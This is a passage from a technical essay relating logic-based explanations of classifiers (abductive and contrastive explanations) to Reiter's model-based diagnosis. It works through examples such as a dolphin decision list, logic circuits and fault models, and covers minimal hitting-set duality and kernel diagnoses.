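| 1, 4 | x₁ = 0, x₄ = 2 | none | {1, 4} is a conflict set |
| 1, 3 | x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | {2, 4} is a diagnosis |
| 2, 3, 4 | x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 2 | (1, 1, 1, 2) | {1} is a diagnosis |

The last four checks determine which of the sixteen subsets of the features are conflict sets, since every subset either contains {1, 2} or {1, 4} or lies inside {1, 3} or {2, 3, 4}. The minimal conflict sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 4}, the AXps we found earlier from the definition.

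Their minimal hitting sets are {1} and {2, 4}, the two CXps. Someone who insisted that the list had not classed this animal as a dolphin would have to suppose that it has gills after all, or that its teeth and length both differ from the record.

### A constant classifier and an unused feature

Suppose that κ predicts c for every point. Then no point makes Obs true, so SD and Obs are inconsistent even without assuming that any feature is normal. The empty set is therefore the only minimal conflict set, and by Reiter's Proposition 3.1, there is no diagnosis.

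Both results make sense as explanations. No feature has to keep its value for the class to be c, so the only AXp is the empty set. No change to the input could produce another class, so there is no CXp. The duality also holds. A collection that contains the empty set has no hitting sets, because no set can share an element with the empty set. In the other direction, every set is a hitting set for an empty collection, and the minimal one is the empty set. Marques-Silva and Létoffé et al. both avoid this case by requiring that κ is not constant. The opposite extreme, in which the empty set is a diagnosis, cannot occur because v itself has class c.

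No rule of the decision list tests feature 3, the beak. Adding it to a set of features, or removing it, therefore never changes whether the set is a conflict set or a diagnosis. It belongs to three of the six conflict sets and five of the ten diagnoses, but to none of the minimal ones. In the diagnosis {2, 3, 4}, for example, the beak is abnormal, but {2, 4} is already a diagnosis without it.

A component that belongs to no minimal conflict set belongs to no minimal diagnosis. Let H be a minimal diagnosis and i one of its members. H is a minimal hitting set of the minimal conflict sets, so H \ {i} misses at least one of them. H hits that conflict set, so the set must contain i. The same argument works with minimal conflict sets and minimal diagnoses swapped. This is why the features that appear in the AXps of an instance are exactly those that appear in its CXps.

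### Should the classifier belong to the description or the observation?

Marques-Silva concedes that his reduction may seem "somewhat artificial". In the adder problem, SD describes the device and Obs lists five measured digits. In the reduction, SD contains little more than the input values, and Obs includes the entire classifier, which may be a neural network with thousands of weights. He suggests that the computation of κ could be part of SD instead, provided it always works correctly.

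Let y be the classifier's output. We add y = κ(x) to SD and replace Obs with y ≠ c. SD now describes a working classifier whose inputs may be abnormal, and Obs concerns only the output.

Moving κ into SD leaves the explanations unchanged, because the definitions of a conflict set and a diagnosis use only the union of SD and Obs. In the new version, this union contains y = κ(x) and y ≠ c. Some value of y satisfies both exactly when κ(x) ≠ c, which is the old observation. The same points x and abnormality values therefore remain possible, so all conflict sets and diagnoses stay the same, including those that are not minimal. The only difference in the edge cases is where the contradiction arises for a constant classifier. In the original version, Obs is inconsistent by itself, whereas with κ in SD, SD and Obs are each consistent but their union is not.

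Marques-Silva notes that other variations are possible but lists none. One could also move the input values into Obs. If rᵢ is the recorded value of feature i, then ¬Ab(i) → xᵢ = rᵢ goes into SD and rᵢ = vᵢ goes into Obs. SD then describes the classifier and its input channels, and no longer has to change from one instance to the next. This looks much more like the adder, since Obs now consists of recorded inputs and a reported output, but the reported output is still false however the formulas are arranged.

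Bertossi also puts the classifier in the model and only the opposite output in the observation, although he lets abnormal features behave differently.

### The same duality without an abnormality predicate

The duality does not depend on any of these encodings. Ignatiev and colleagues proved it in 2020 without Ab, using two notions from the study of inconsistent formulas. Suppose B is a set of statements that must hold, R is a set of statements we are willing to drop, and B and R together are inconsistent.

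- A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a subset-minimal U ⊆ R such that B ∪ U ⊨ ⊥.
- A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a subset-minimal T ⊆ R such that B ∪ (R \ T) ⊭ ⊥.

An MUS is a set of statements that causes a contradiction, which disappears if any one of them is removed. An MCS is a minimal set of statements whose removal makes the whole formula consistent. In an example from Marques-Silva, R contains the statements p, q and r, while B rules out p together with q, and also p together with r. The MUSes are {p, q} and {p, r}. Dropping either p or both q and r restores consistency, so the MCSes are {p} and {q, r}.

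For a classifier, let R contain the statements xᵢ = vᵢ, one for each feature, and let B be κ(x) ≠ c. A set of these statements entails κ(x) = c exactly when it is inconsistent with κ(x) ≠ c. The MUSes are therefore the AXps, and the MCSes are the CXps. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the duality between AXps and CXps in one line from Theorem 4.4 and Corollary 4.5 of Reiter's paper.

Their own example shows why the duality is useful. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item in a discussion forum. The user skips long items. Among short items, the user reads those that start a new thread, and reads follow-ups only if the author is known. The instance is a short item by a known author that starts a new thread and is read at work, and the prediction is "reads". The researchers concluded from inspecting the tree that the only AXp is {length, thread}. But {length, author}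 is another, because the user reads a short item by a known author whether it starts a thread or follows one up. Computing the AXps from the CXps reveals the omission. One CXp is {length}, and the other is {thread, author}, since the user would skip a short follow-up by an unknown author. The minimal hitting sets of these two CXps are the two AXps, {length, thread} and {length, author}.

Specialists in diagnosis knew the correspondence before 2020. In 2015, Koitz and Wotawa noted in *SAT-Based Abductive Diagnosis* that Reiter's minimal conflict sets amount to MUSes and his minimal diagnoses to MCSes. In the abnormality encoding, assuming ¬Ab(i) enforces the statement xᵢ = vᵢ, while allowing Ab(i) to be true has the same effect as dropping the statement from R.

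The abnormality encoding keeps Ab(i) in the language after we give up the assumption that feature i is normal. We can then state what an abnormal feature is allowed to do, or that two features are never abnormal together. If we simply dropped a statement from R, we would have no variable with which to express such conditions. The encoding also puts the problem into the form that diagnostic programs accept, and Marques-Silva suggested testing how well those programs handle explanation problems. It requires m extra variables and doesn't help prove duality.

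Both formulations concern a single instance, because the values in v appear in SD or in R. The survey also covers a duality that concerns the whole classifier. It relates combinations of feature values that guarantee a class to combinations that rule the class out. In the dolphin list, {x₁ = 1} and {x₂ = 0, x₄ = 1} each guarantee class 0. The minimal combinations that rule it out are {x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1}, {x₁ = 0, x₄ = 0} and {x₁ = 0, x₄ = 2}, although the survey's table omits the last one. Any combination that guarantees class 0 and any combination that rules it out assign different values to at least one feature.

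### Why an abductive explanation is a conflict set

Under the reduction, an abductive explanation is a conflict set in Reiter's method, and the diagnoses are the contrastive explanations. This terminology looks wrong next to the usage in diagnosis, where "abductive" is the name of a rival to Reiter's method and the explanation of an observation is a diagnosis.

Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, describe the two methods as the main paradigms of model-based diagnosis. Both look for a set of abnormal components, which must either "entail or excuse" what the observer saw. Reiter's method, consistency-based diagnosis, only requires an excuse: the abnormal components must make the observation possible. Abductive diagnosis requires that they entail it. Koitz and Wotawa define an abductive diagnosis as a set of hypotheses Δ which, together with a theory Th, satisfies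 two conditions:

Δ ∪ Th ⊨ Obs and Δ ∪ Th ⊭ ⊥.

The methods therefore need different models. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* notes that an abductive method assumes the possible faults are known, while a consistency-based method can work from correct behaviour alone. Koitz and Wotawa take their models from tables in which engineers record how each part can fail and what the effects are. In their example of a wind turbine's power converter, corrosion or fatigue of the fan affects the cabinet temperature and the turbine's power output, while fatigue of a transistor affects two other temperatures and the power output. If a technician observes only that the power output is off, each of the three faults is an abductive diagnosis. If the cabinet temperature is also off, the two fan faults remain diagnoses, but transistor fatigue alone does not, because it does not entail the change in cabinet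 temperature.

Checking only for consistency would reveal little with this model. Its rules lead only from faults to effects, so in ordinary logic a deviation in power is consistent with every part working properly. Conversely, abductive diagnosis would yield no explanation with Reiter's description of the adder, because SD does not determine what an abnormal gate does. If X1 is abnormal, it may output 0, which would produce the observed digits, but it may also output 1. No set of faulty gates therefore entails the observation.

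An AXp fits both methods because a set of feature values entails "the class is c" exactly when it contradicts "the class is not c". In abductive diagnosis, the theory is κ, the hypotheses are the statements xᵢ = vᵢ, and the observation is the classifier's actual output, c. The minimal abductive diagnoses are then the AXps. In consistency-based diagnosis, the observation is instead "the class is not c", and the AXps are the minimal conflict sets.

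| | Consistency-based diagnosis | Abductive diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| What a diagnosis must do | be consistent with the observation | entail the observation |
| Observation about the classifier | κ(x) ≠ c | κ(x) = c |
| Role of an AXp | minimal conflict set | minimal diagnosis |
| Role of a CXp | minimal diagnosis | minimal hitting set of the minimal diagnoses |

Even in the abductive column, an AXp is an unusual diagnosis because its hypotheses are that certain features are normal, whereas the wind turbine's hypotheses are faults. The classifier needs no fault model, because κ determines the class once enough features have their values in v. A CXp could not be an abductive diagnosis of the untrue output. Letting the dolphin's teeth and length vary makes class 0 possible but does not entail it, since the animal stays in class 1 under most changes to those two features.

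Every method for finding abductive explanations (AXps) also finds minimal conflict sets of a consistency-based problem, so explainable AI has neglected consistency-based diagnosis less than it appears. Bertossi classes abduction, or "sufficient explanations", as a separate form of model-based diagnosis that is used in explainable AI, and says that consistency-based diagnosis has received much less attention there, which is fair as a description of the literature's vocabulary.

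### The dispute over the word "abductive"

Abductive explanations are so named because Ignatiev and colleagues first computed them by logical abduction. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the paper on duality, gives this reason for the name. A later survey, *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), treats abduction and prime implicants as equivalent views of the same explanations. Marques-Silva prefers abduction because it also covers classifiers with more than two values per feature and models that predict numbers.

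Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, object that the term "is misused", because abduction is not restricted to samples. An AXp can only repeat values from the instance. If it includes a real-valued feature, such as a patient's cholesterol level, it fixes that feature at one exact value, so the explanation covers a slice of the feature space with no volume. Abduction in general allows any formula as a hypothesis, including one that relates age to cholesterol.

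Labbaf and colleagues propose explanations of this broader kind. A "space explanation" of class c is any formula φ that only points of class c satisfy. They compute φ from a solver's proof that the given input cannot have another class. For a neural network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features, AXps left 38 per cent of the features free on average and fixed the others at their exact values. The proof-based formulas fixed no feature at its exact value, but they were harder to read, with an average of 51 equations and inequalities, compared with about eight for an AXp.

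Létoffé and colleagues refer to this criticism as an "emergent controversy" and answer it in an appendix. They use the definition of logic-based abduction by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob, in which a problem consists of a theory, a set of possible hypotheses and a manifestation to explain. A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the manifestation. For simplicity, they assume that all features and the output are true-or-false variables. The construction has three parts:

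- The theory R contains a logical encoding of the classifier, the statement hᵢ ↔ (xᵢ ↔ vᵢ) for each feature, and the statement o ↔ (κ(x) ↔ κ(v)).
- The hypotheses are h₁, …, hₘ, where hᵢ means that feature i has its value in v.
- The manifestation is o, which means that the class is the same as for v.

Every set X of hypotheses is consistent with R, because the point v makes all of them true. The only remaining condition is R ∪ X ⊨ o, which holds exactly when the corresponding features form a weak AXp. The subset-minimal solutions are the AXps.

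This proof establishes that finding an AXp is a case of logic-based abduction, but not that abduction is limited to such cases. Labbaf and colleagues never denied that AXps meet the definition. In a single sentence of their review of related work, they object to the choice of hypotheses. Eiter and Gottlob's definition leaves that choice to whoever poses the problem, so taking the values in v as the only hypotheses is legitimate, and "misused" is too strong. Labbaf and colleagues are right, however, that these hypotheses cannot express a relation between two features, and the appendix does not address that complaint.

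Stricter definitions of abduction also admit AXps, except in one case. *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026) also requires that neither the background theory nor the hypothesis entails the observation on its own. The values in an AXp entail nothing about the class without a description of κ. The description of κ entails the class on its own only if the classifier is constant, so the empty AXp of a constant classifier would not count as an explanation.

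*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, takes a third position, treating abductive explanations as deductive explanations with an added procedure for selecting the premises. This view fits AXps well, because the search only selects which of the input's known values to include. In Boutilier and Becher's example of abduction, someone sees wet grass and supposes that the sprinkler was on. But rain may have wet the grass instead, and if the water main were broken, turning on the sprinkler would not wet the grass. They conclude that a general account of abduction must allow for exceptions and rank hypotheses by plausibility. An AXp needs neither provision, because its hypotheses are the recorded values of the input, which are not in doubt, and its guarantee has no exceptions within the feature space.

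## The reverse direction: a diagnosis problem as the explanation of a classifier

A program that explains a classifier's predictions can also diagnose a device if a classifier represents the device. Bertossi describes such a classifier, his consistency classifier, which consists of a system description and a solver. It takes as input which components are abnormal and what the observer measured, and outputs "yes" if this input is consistent with the system description and "no" otherwise.

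### A classifier built from two gates

Bertossi's example is a circuit in which an and-gate A feeds an or-gate O. A receives the inputs a and b and sends its output x to O. The other input of O is c, and its output d is the output of the circuit. The system description consists of two statements:

- ¬Ab(A) → (x ↔ (a ∧ b))
- ¬Ab(O) → (d ↔ (x ∨ c))

The observer finds that a and c are true and that b and d are false. The output is wrong, because a working or-gate with c true would make d true.

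The classifier has six true-or-false features: Ab(A), Ab(O), a, b, c and d. The internal signal x is not a feature, so the solver looks for a value of x that satisfies both statements. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which combines two normal gates with the observed values, no value of x satisfies both, so the output is "no". If O is abnormal instead, the output is "yes".

If all six features could vary, an explanation of the "no" would mix gates with measurements. The only AXp would be {Ab(O), c, d}, because a working or-gate cannot output 0 while c is 1. The CXps would be {Ab(O)}, {c} and {d}, and the last two suggest that the observer misread a value. A diagnosis assumes the measurements are correct, so Bertossi declares them exogenous, which means that no explanation may change them. We get the same effect by building the observation into the classifier and keeping only the abnormality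 values as features, which leaves four points in the feature space.

| Ab(A) | Ab(O) | What follows from the observation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | O must output 1, since c = 1 | inconsistent |
| 1 | 0 | O must output 1, whatever A does | inconsistent |
| 0 | 1 | O may output 0 | consistent |
| 1 | 1 | O may output 0 | consistent |

The instance to explain is (0, 0), in which every component is normal and the class is "inconsistent". Holding O normal guarantees this class, but holding only A normal does not, so {O} is the only AXp. Making O abnormal changes the class, but making only A abnormal does not, so {O} is also the only CXp. In diagnosis terms, {O} is the only minimal conflict set and the only minimal diagnosis.

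### Why the explanations are conflict sets and diagnoses

The same construction works for any diagnosis problem (SD, Comps, Obs). Number the components from 1 to n, and let u = (u₁, …, uₙ) be a point whose values are all 0 or 1. Define κ(u) as "consistent" if

SD ∪ Obs ∪ {Ab(i) : uᵢ = 1} ∪ {¬Ab(i) : uᵢ = 0} ⊭ ⊥,

and as "inconsistent" otherwise. The class of u is therefore "consistent" exactly when the components with value 1 form a diagnosis. The instance is v = (0, …, 0), whose class is "inconsistent" whenever the device needs a diagnosis at all.

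Let C be a set of components. Each line below is equivalent to the one before it.

1. C is a weak AXp of v.
2. κ(u) is "inconsistent" for every point u with uᵢ = 0 for all i ∈ C.
3. No assignment of truth values makes SD and Obs true and every component in C normal.
4. C is a conflict set.

Line 3 follows from line 2 because each assignment of truth values determines which components are abnormal. Each assignment therefore belongs to exactly one point u, so ruling out all the points rules out all the assignments.

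The contrastive half follows from the abductive half. A set Y is a weak CXp exactly when Comps \ Y is not a weak AXp, and Y restores consistency exactly when Comps \ Y is not a conflict set. The weak CXps are therefore the sets that restore consistency. The minimal such sets are the CXps and, by Reiter's Proposition 3.4, also the minimal diagnoses. The argument does not depend on how SD describes abnormal components, so it covers strong fault models as well as weak ones.

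This result follows directly from the definitions, but Bertossi does not state it. He links diagnoses to actual causes, a notion from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In a diagnosis problem, a component is an actual cause if making it abnormal restores consistency, either on its own or after a change to other components that does not restore consistency by itself. Those other components are its contingency set. Bertossi states in Proposition 1 that, for weak fault models, a component is an actual cause with minimal contingency set Γ exactly when the component and Γ together form a minimal diagnosis.

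In Reiter's full adder, X1 is an actual cause with an empty contingency set. X2 is an actual cause with either {A2} or {O1}, and A2 and O1 are both actual causes with {X2}. A1 is not an actual cause. Bertossi uses the sizes of the contingency sets to compute responsibility scores. Adding each cause to each of its minimal contingency sets gives the three minimal diagnoses, so Proposition 1 already contains the CXps in another form, but it does not contain the AXps. Bertossi leaves abductive explanations out of his paper and names their connection with diagnosis as a subject for further work.

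### What one evaluation costs

An ordinary classifier is quick to run, but each evaluation of a consistency classifier is a satisfiability problem, in which the solver must find values for all the internal signals or prove that none exist. Stern and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete in general, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. For some systems, including the two-gate circuit, the solver can use a faster method, repeatedly deriving the values forced by those already known. In that circuit, a normal O and c = 1 force d to be 1.

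Explanation methods that run the classifier many times are therefore less attractive. One such method is the program Anchor, which looks for feature values that make a class highly likely. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) reports that Anchor ran the classifier it was explaining an average of 1,217 times on one dataset and 2,967 times on another. With a consistency classifier, each run would be a call to a solver.

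Their own method needs far fewer runs, but works only for monotone classifiers. Like the solver-based search for an AXp described earlier, it tries to free each feature once. For each one, it runs the classifier twice instead of calling a solver, first with the free features at their lowest values and then at their highest. If both runs give the same class, every point in between has that class too. One of their examples is a student with full marks in a quiz and an exam, half marks for homework and no optional project, whose grade is an A. Setting the quiz mark to 0 lowers the grade to C, and setting the exam mark to 0 instead lowers it to E. The other two marks make no difference, so the AXp consists of quiz and exam.

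Under a weak fault model, the consistency classifier is monotone too, because every superset of a diagnosis is a diagnosis. The method needs only one run per component, since the lowest values are those of v, whose class we know. But it is no longer guaranteed to take polynomial time, because that requires a polynomial-time classifier, and each of the n runs is now a satisfiability problem. Slow evaluation is already a problem with ordinary models. When Marques-Silva and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions, using a tool that forces them to be monotone, each instance took 106 seconds on average, and running the classifier accounted for 99.99 per cent of that time.

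The comparison can still save work in diagnosis. *Approximate Model-Based Diagnosis Using Greedy Stochastic Search* (2014) analyses a randomised program that finds a minimal diagnosis under a weak fault model. The worst-case bound on its consistency checks is proportional to n², where n is the number of components. A single pass needs only n checks if it starts with every component abnormal and tries to make each one normal in turn. A component that fails this test never needs retesting, because making more components normal can only add contradictions.

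A monotone classifier may look like an easy case, but the dolphin shows where the difficulty has gone. The forward reduction turned its explanation into a diagnosis problem. The consistency classifier of that problem outputs "consistent" exactly when

Ab(1) ∨ (Ab(2) ∧ Ab(4)).

This classifier is monotone, but the original decision list is not, because the class of an animal with no gills and few teeth goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 as its length increases. The two classifiers have the same AXps and CXps. The same construction turns any explanation problem into one with the same answers about a monotone classifier with true-or-false features. However, the decision list needs at most three tests to classify an animal. Running the new classifier includes the search that used to be part of finding an explanation, since it has to determine whether any animal that matches the dolphin on the normal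 features has class 0.

For the same reason, checking a single conflict set costs no more than before. We give the solver SD, Obs and the statement ¬Ab(i) for each component i in the set, and leave the other abnormality values open. The solver then looks for those values and the internal signals together, in one consistency check. With an ordinary classifier given as a Boolean formula, testing a proposed explanation is hard even though evaluation is easy. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that the test is co-NP-complete for several kinds of explanation, which makes it as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. For a consistency classifier, the two tasks are simply close to each other in difficulty. (This holds for explanations of "inconsistent". Explaining "consistent" can be harder under a strong fault model, since each combination of abnormality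 values may need different internal signals.)

So how much computation the reduction adds depends on the explainer. A program that only runs the classifier must solve a satisfiability problem at every step. A program that gives the solver a formula for "the class is not c" does no extra computation, because here that formula is SD ∪ Obs. Diagnosis researchers have also tried to make evaluation fast again by rewriting SD in advance, for instance as a decision diagram, much as Shih and colleagues did with Bayesian network classifiers. Stern and colleagues report that inference then usually takes time linear in the size of the new description, but that this size may be exponential in the number of components.

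### The general duality

Neither reduction depends on anything specific to gates or features. Let R be a finite set and P a property of its subsets. P is monotone if, whenever it holds for a set, it also holds for every superset of that set within R. In *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, Marques-Silva and Janota (2014) give "has at least K elements" as an example of a monotone property and "has an odd number of elements" as an example of one that is not monotone. The 80 per cent tolerance discussed earlier is not monotone either.

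For any monotone P, define a second property P*:

P*(S) holds if and only if P(R \ S) does not.

P* is monotone as well. If S ⊆ T, then R \ T ⊆ R \ S, so when P fails for R \ S it also fails for R \ T. Applying the definition twice gives back P.

These are the two families in Slaney's general theorem, where each family consists of exactly the hitting sets of the other. The earlier proof for conflict sets and the sets that restore consistency used only monotonicity and complements, so it applies here unchanged. Since R is finite, the minimal sets in each family are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sets in the other.

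| Elements of R | P: the set … | P*: the set … |
|---|---|---|
| components | is a conflict set | restores consistency |
| features | is a weak AXp | is a weak CXp |
| statements we may drop | contradicts the background | leaves a consistent remainder when dropped |

To reduce one of these problems to another, it is enough to match the elements of R and show that the two versions of P agree. The versions of P* and the minimal sets then agree too. *Sound, Complete, Linear-Space, Best-First Diagnosis Search* (2020) lists the relation between a set and its complement as a basic fact for conflicts and diagnoses, and Marques-Silva and colleagues do the same for features. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves this duality even for inputs with some unknown values, as long as the known ones suffice for the prediction.

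*The Sets of Power* (2024) calls a minimal set with property P a "minimal set" and a minimal set with property P* a "minimal break", and treats every minimal set as an explanation of why P holds for R. This reading fits any monotone property because we can always build a matching classifier. Its features are the elements of R, and it outputs 0 exactly when P holds for the set of features with value 0. If P holds for R, the AXps of the point (0, …, 0) are the minimal sets of P.

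Rodler and Schekotihin (2018) take a similar approach in *Reducing Model-Based Diagnosis to Knowledge Base Debugging*. They remove the abnormality predicate, put the statements about the gates' normal behaviour into a set of possibly faulty sentences, and treat the wiring and the measurements as correct. For Reiter's adder, they get the same two minimal conflict sets and three minimal diagnoses, with sentences in place of gates. Knowledge base debugging is broader than Reiter's problem because a user can also list sentences that the repaired set must entail and others that it must not.

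A database can produce the adder's pattern without any device. In an example from Bertossi and Salimi (2015), in *From Causes for Database Queries to Repairs and Model-Based Diagnosis and Back*, a table S lists a₂, a₃ and a₄, and a table R lists the pairs (a₄, a₃), (a₂, a₁) and (a₃, a₃). A query asks whether R contains a pair whose members are both in S. The answer is yes, and there are two minimal sets of entries that make it so:

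- S(a₃) and R(a₃, a₃);
- S(a₃), S(a₄) and R(a₄, a₃).

Deleting S(a₃) alone makes the answer no, and so does deleting R(a₃, a₃) together with either S(a₄) or R(a₄, a₃). The minimal conflict sets and minimal diagnoses have the same structure as the adder's, with S(a₃) in place of X1 and R(a₃, a₃) in place of X2. Bertossi and Salimi treat the unwanted answer as a fault to diagnose and use this connection to derive new complexity results for databases and for diagnosis.

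*Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) gives two conditions for carrying an algorithm over between such problems. The algorithm must use its test for P as a black box that returns only yes or no, and it must not rely on any technique specific to its original problem. To measure how this generality affects speed, Slaney wrote a program that finds a minimum-weight set with any given monotone property, and compared it with earlier programs for particular planning problems. Across 27 planning domains, the general program did about as well as the specialised one. On puzzles about restacking blocks, it was faster in every non-trivial case, mainly because it had a better procedure for finding hitting sets. Slaney did not test it on diagnosis problems, where a slow consistency check could change the result.

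## What an "abnormal" feature is allowed to do: fault models, input constraints and target classes

In the reduction from the 2022 survey, an abnormal feature may take any value, including the one it already has. Bertossi requires an abnormal feature to change. The two rules give the same minimal diagnoses, and so the same CXps, but they differ on larger sets. This difference matters when the question is which changes guarantee a new class, rather than which merely allow one.

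The two rules are different fault models. A weak fault model describes only how normal components behave. A strong fault model also constrains abnormal ones, for instance by stating that a broken gate always outputs 0. For feature i of an instance (v, c), the two encodings are:

- weak, from Marques-Silva: ¬Ab(i) → xᵢ = vᵢ
- strong, from Bertossi: ¬Ab(i) ↔ xᵢ = vᵢ

The two-way arrow adds Ab(i) → xᵢ ≠ vᵢ. Bertossi's features are all true-or-false variables, so an abnormal feature has the opposite of its recorded value.

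### One circuit under both fault models

Bertossi's example is a circuit with four inputs that computes

κ(x) = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄)).

The classifier κ outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and either x₂ = 1 or x₃ = x₄ = 1. For v = (1, 0, 1, 0) the output is 0, so Obs is κ(x) = 1. Bertossi assumes the gates work and lets only the inputs be abnormal.

Under the weak model, a set of features is a diagnosis if some choice of values for them gives output 1. Under the strong model, each set corresponds to a single point, the one that differs from v on exactly those features, and the set is a diagnosis if that point gives output 1.

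| Abnormal features | Weak model | Point under the strong model | Its output | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | diagnosis | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | diagnosis |
| {4} | diagnosis | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | diagnosis |
| {2, 3} | diagnosis | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | diagnosis |
| {1, 2} | diagnosis | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | no |
| {3, 4} | diagnosis | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | no |
| {3} | no | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |

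The weak and strong models differ on the set {1, 2}. The output can be 1 only if x₁ stays at 1. The weak model allows this even when feature 1 is abnormal, whereas the strong model forces x₁ to 0, so the output cannot be 1.

The weak model has twelve diagnoses, namely every set that contains 2 or 4. The strong model has five: {2}, {4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. In both, the minimal diagnoses are {2} and {4}, and the only minimal conflict set is {2, 4}. (The dolphin would not have shown any difference. All ten of its diagnoses remain diagnoses when every abnormal feature has to change.)

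### Why the minimal diagnoses coincide

The weak and strong models agree on minimal diagnoses in general, not just for this circuit. Let C be a set of features that we assume to be normal. Under either model, SD and Obs are consistent with this assumption exactly when C has a witness, a point that agrees with v on C and belongs to another class.

If the statements are consistent, the values of x that satisfy them form a witness, as before, because the strong model includes every statement of the weak one. Conversely, suppose x is a witness for C, and let Ab(i) be true exactly when xᵢ ≠ vᵢ. Then every two-way statement is true, and every feature in C is normal.

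The two models therefore have the same conflict sets and the same sets that restore consistency. By Reiter's Proposition 3.4, the minimal diagnoses are the minimal sets that restore consistency, so the two models also have the same minimal diagnoses. Features may have any number of values.

The proof requires that the strong model rule out only the old value. Suppose we add to the dolphin's description that an abnormal length can only be the shortest one, Ab(4) → x₄ = 0. The third rule of the list requires x₄ = 1, so {2, 4} is no longer a diagnosis, and {1} is the only minimal diagnosis left.

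### Do one-way implications lose the change?

For minimal diagnoses, one-way implications do change the inputs as intended, although Bertossi writes that they "would not produce the intended changes of input values". Let feature 2 of the circuit be abnormal and the others normal, so that x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. Obs requires output 1, which is possible only if x₂ = 1. The solver therefore has to change x₂ to satisfy the observation, although no statement about Ab(2) requires the change.

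This happens with every minimal diagnosis Δ. If a witness left some feature i in Δ at its old value, that witness would show that Δ \ {i} restores consistency, so Δ would not be minimal.

The remark does hold for sets such as {1, 2}, where the weak model lets x₁ stay as it is. It also holds for a program that sets the inputs and then runs the classifier, since such a program cannot use the desired output to work out the missing values. Bertossi notes that his method works for a classifier whose inner workings are unknown. The strong model has an advantage for such a classifier because, with two-valued features, the abnormality values fix the whole input, so one run of the classifier tests one set.

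He also proposes a weak version, which keeps the one-way implications but redefines a diagnosis so that abnormal inputs take their opposite values. For the circuit, this gives the same five diagnoses as the two-way implications. This version is weak only in its formulas, because the definition of a diagnosis now contains the fault model.

The choice also affects the consistency classifier. Under the strong model with two-valued features, this classifier is κ with each input recoded as "changed" or "unchanged". It needs no search and runs as fast as κ, but it is no longer monotone unless κ is monotone in the recoded inputs.

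### When minimal diagnoses do not describe the rest

Under a weak fault model, the minimal diagnoses are enough to recover all the others, because a set is a diagnosis exactly when it contains a minimal one. De Kleer and colleagues use an example with two inverters to show that this can fail under a strong fault model.

An inverter outputs the opposite of its input, so two in a row should return the original digit. The input is 0 and the observed output is 1. If nothing is known about faults, either inverter may be abnormal, or both. A fault model might allow an abnormal inverter only to stick at 0 or to pass its input on unchanged. If the second inverter is abnormal, it must then be passing on a 1 from the first. But if the first is abnormal too, it outputs 0 under either fault. Each inverter alone is still a minimal diagnosis, but the pair is no longer a diagnosis.

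A conflict set lists components that cannot all be normal, so it cannot express "not both abnormal". De Kleer and colleagues therefore replace conflict sets with clauses, which are statements of the form Ab(i) or ¬Ab(i) joined by "or", and consider every clause that SD and Obs entail. The conflict set {2, 4} becomes Ab(2) ∨ Ab(4). The inverters also yield the clause ¬Ab(I₁) ∨ ¬Ab(I₂). They prove that all supersets of minimal diagnoses are diagnoses if and only if no minimal entailed clause contains a negated Ab.

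A sufficient condition is easier to check: when we write SD and Obs themselves as clauses, Ab never occurs negated. The weak encoding passes, since its clauses are xᵢ = vᵢ ∨ Ab(i). The strong encoding adds xᵢ ≠ vᵢ ∨ ¬Ab(i) and fails. For the circuit, it has three minimal clauses:

- ¬Ab(1)
- Ab(2) ∨ Ab(4)
- Ab(2) ∨ ¬Ab(3)

Feature 1 must keep its value, and if feature 2 also keeps its value, feature 3 must too. Only the clause without negations corresponds to a conflict set in Reiter's sense.

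### Partial and kernel diagnoses

De Kleer and colleagues describe all diagnoses compactly by allowing a diagnosis to leave some components undecided. A partial diagnosis is a consistent conjunction of statements Ab(i) and ¬Ab(i) about some of the components, such that any choice of Ab or ¬Ab for the remaining components completes a diagnosis. A kernel diagnosis is a partial diagnosis that contains no smaller partial diagnosis. Every diagnosis contains at least one kernel diagnosis.

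The kernel diagnoses are the prime implicants of the minimal clauses, that is, the minimal conjunctions that entail all of them. We can find them by multiplying out, as we did for the adder:

¬Ab(1) ∧ (Ab(2) ∨ Ab(4)) ∧ (Ab(2) ∨ ¬Ab(3)).

Choosing Ab(2) satisfies both brackets. Without it, we need Ab(4) and ¬Ab(3). The circuit therefore has two kernel diagnoses:

- ¬Ab(1) ∧ Ab(2)
- ¬Ab(1) ∧ ¬Ab(3) ∧ Ab(4)

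The conjunction with Ab(2) covers {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and the other covers {4} and, again, {2, 4}. Together they cover all five diagnoses under the strong model. Under the weak model, the kernel diagnoses are Ab(2) and Ab(4), one for each minimal diagnosis.

Kernel diagnoses can be more numerous than minimal ones. De Kleer and colleagues return to the device with three multipliers and two adders, but make the implications in its model two-way, so that an abnormal part must output a wrong number. The device still has the same four minimal diagnoses, but it has six kernel diagnoses. The set {M1, M2}, for example, is no longer a diagnosis, because if M2 outputs a wrong number while M3 and A2 work, A2 cannot output the correct 12 that the observer saw. De Kleer and colleagues warn that, in bad cases, a system can have exponentially more kernel diagnoses than diagnoses.

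### Kernel diagnoses as guaranteed changes

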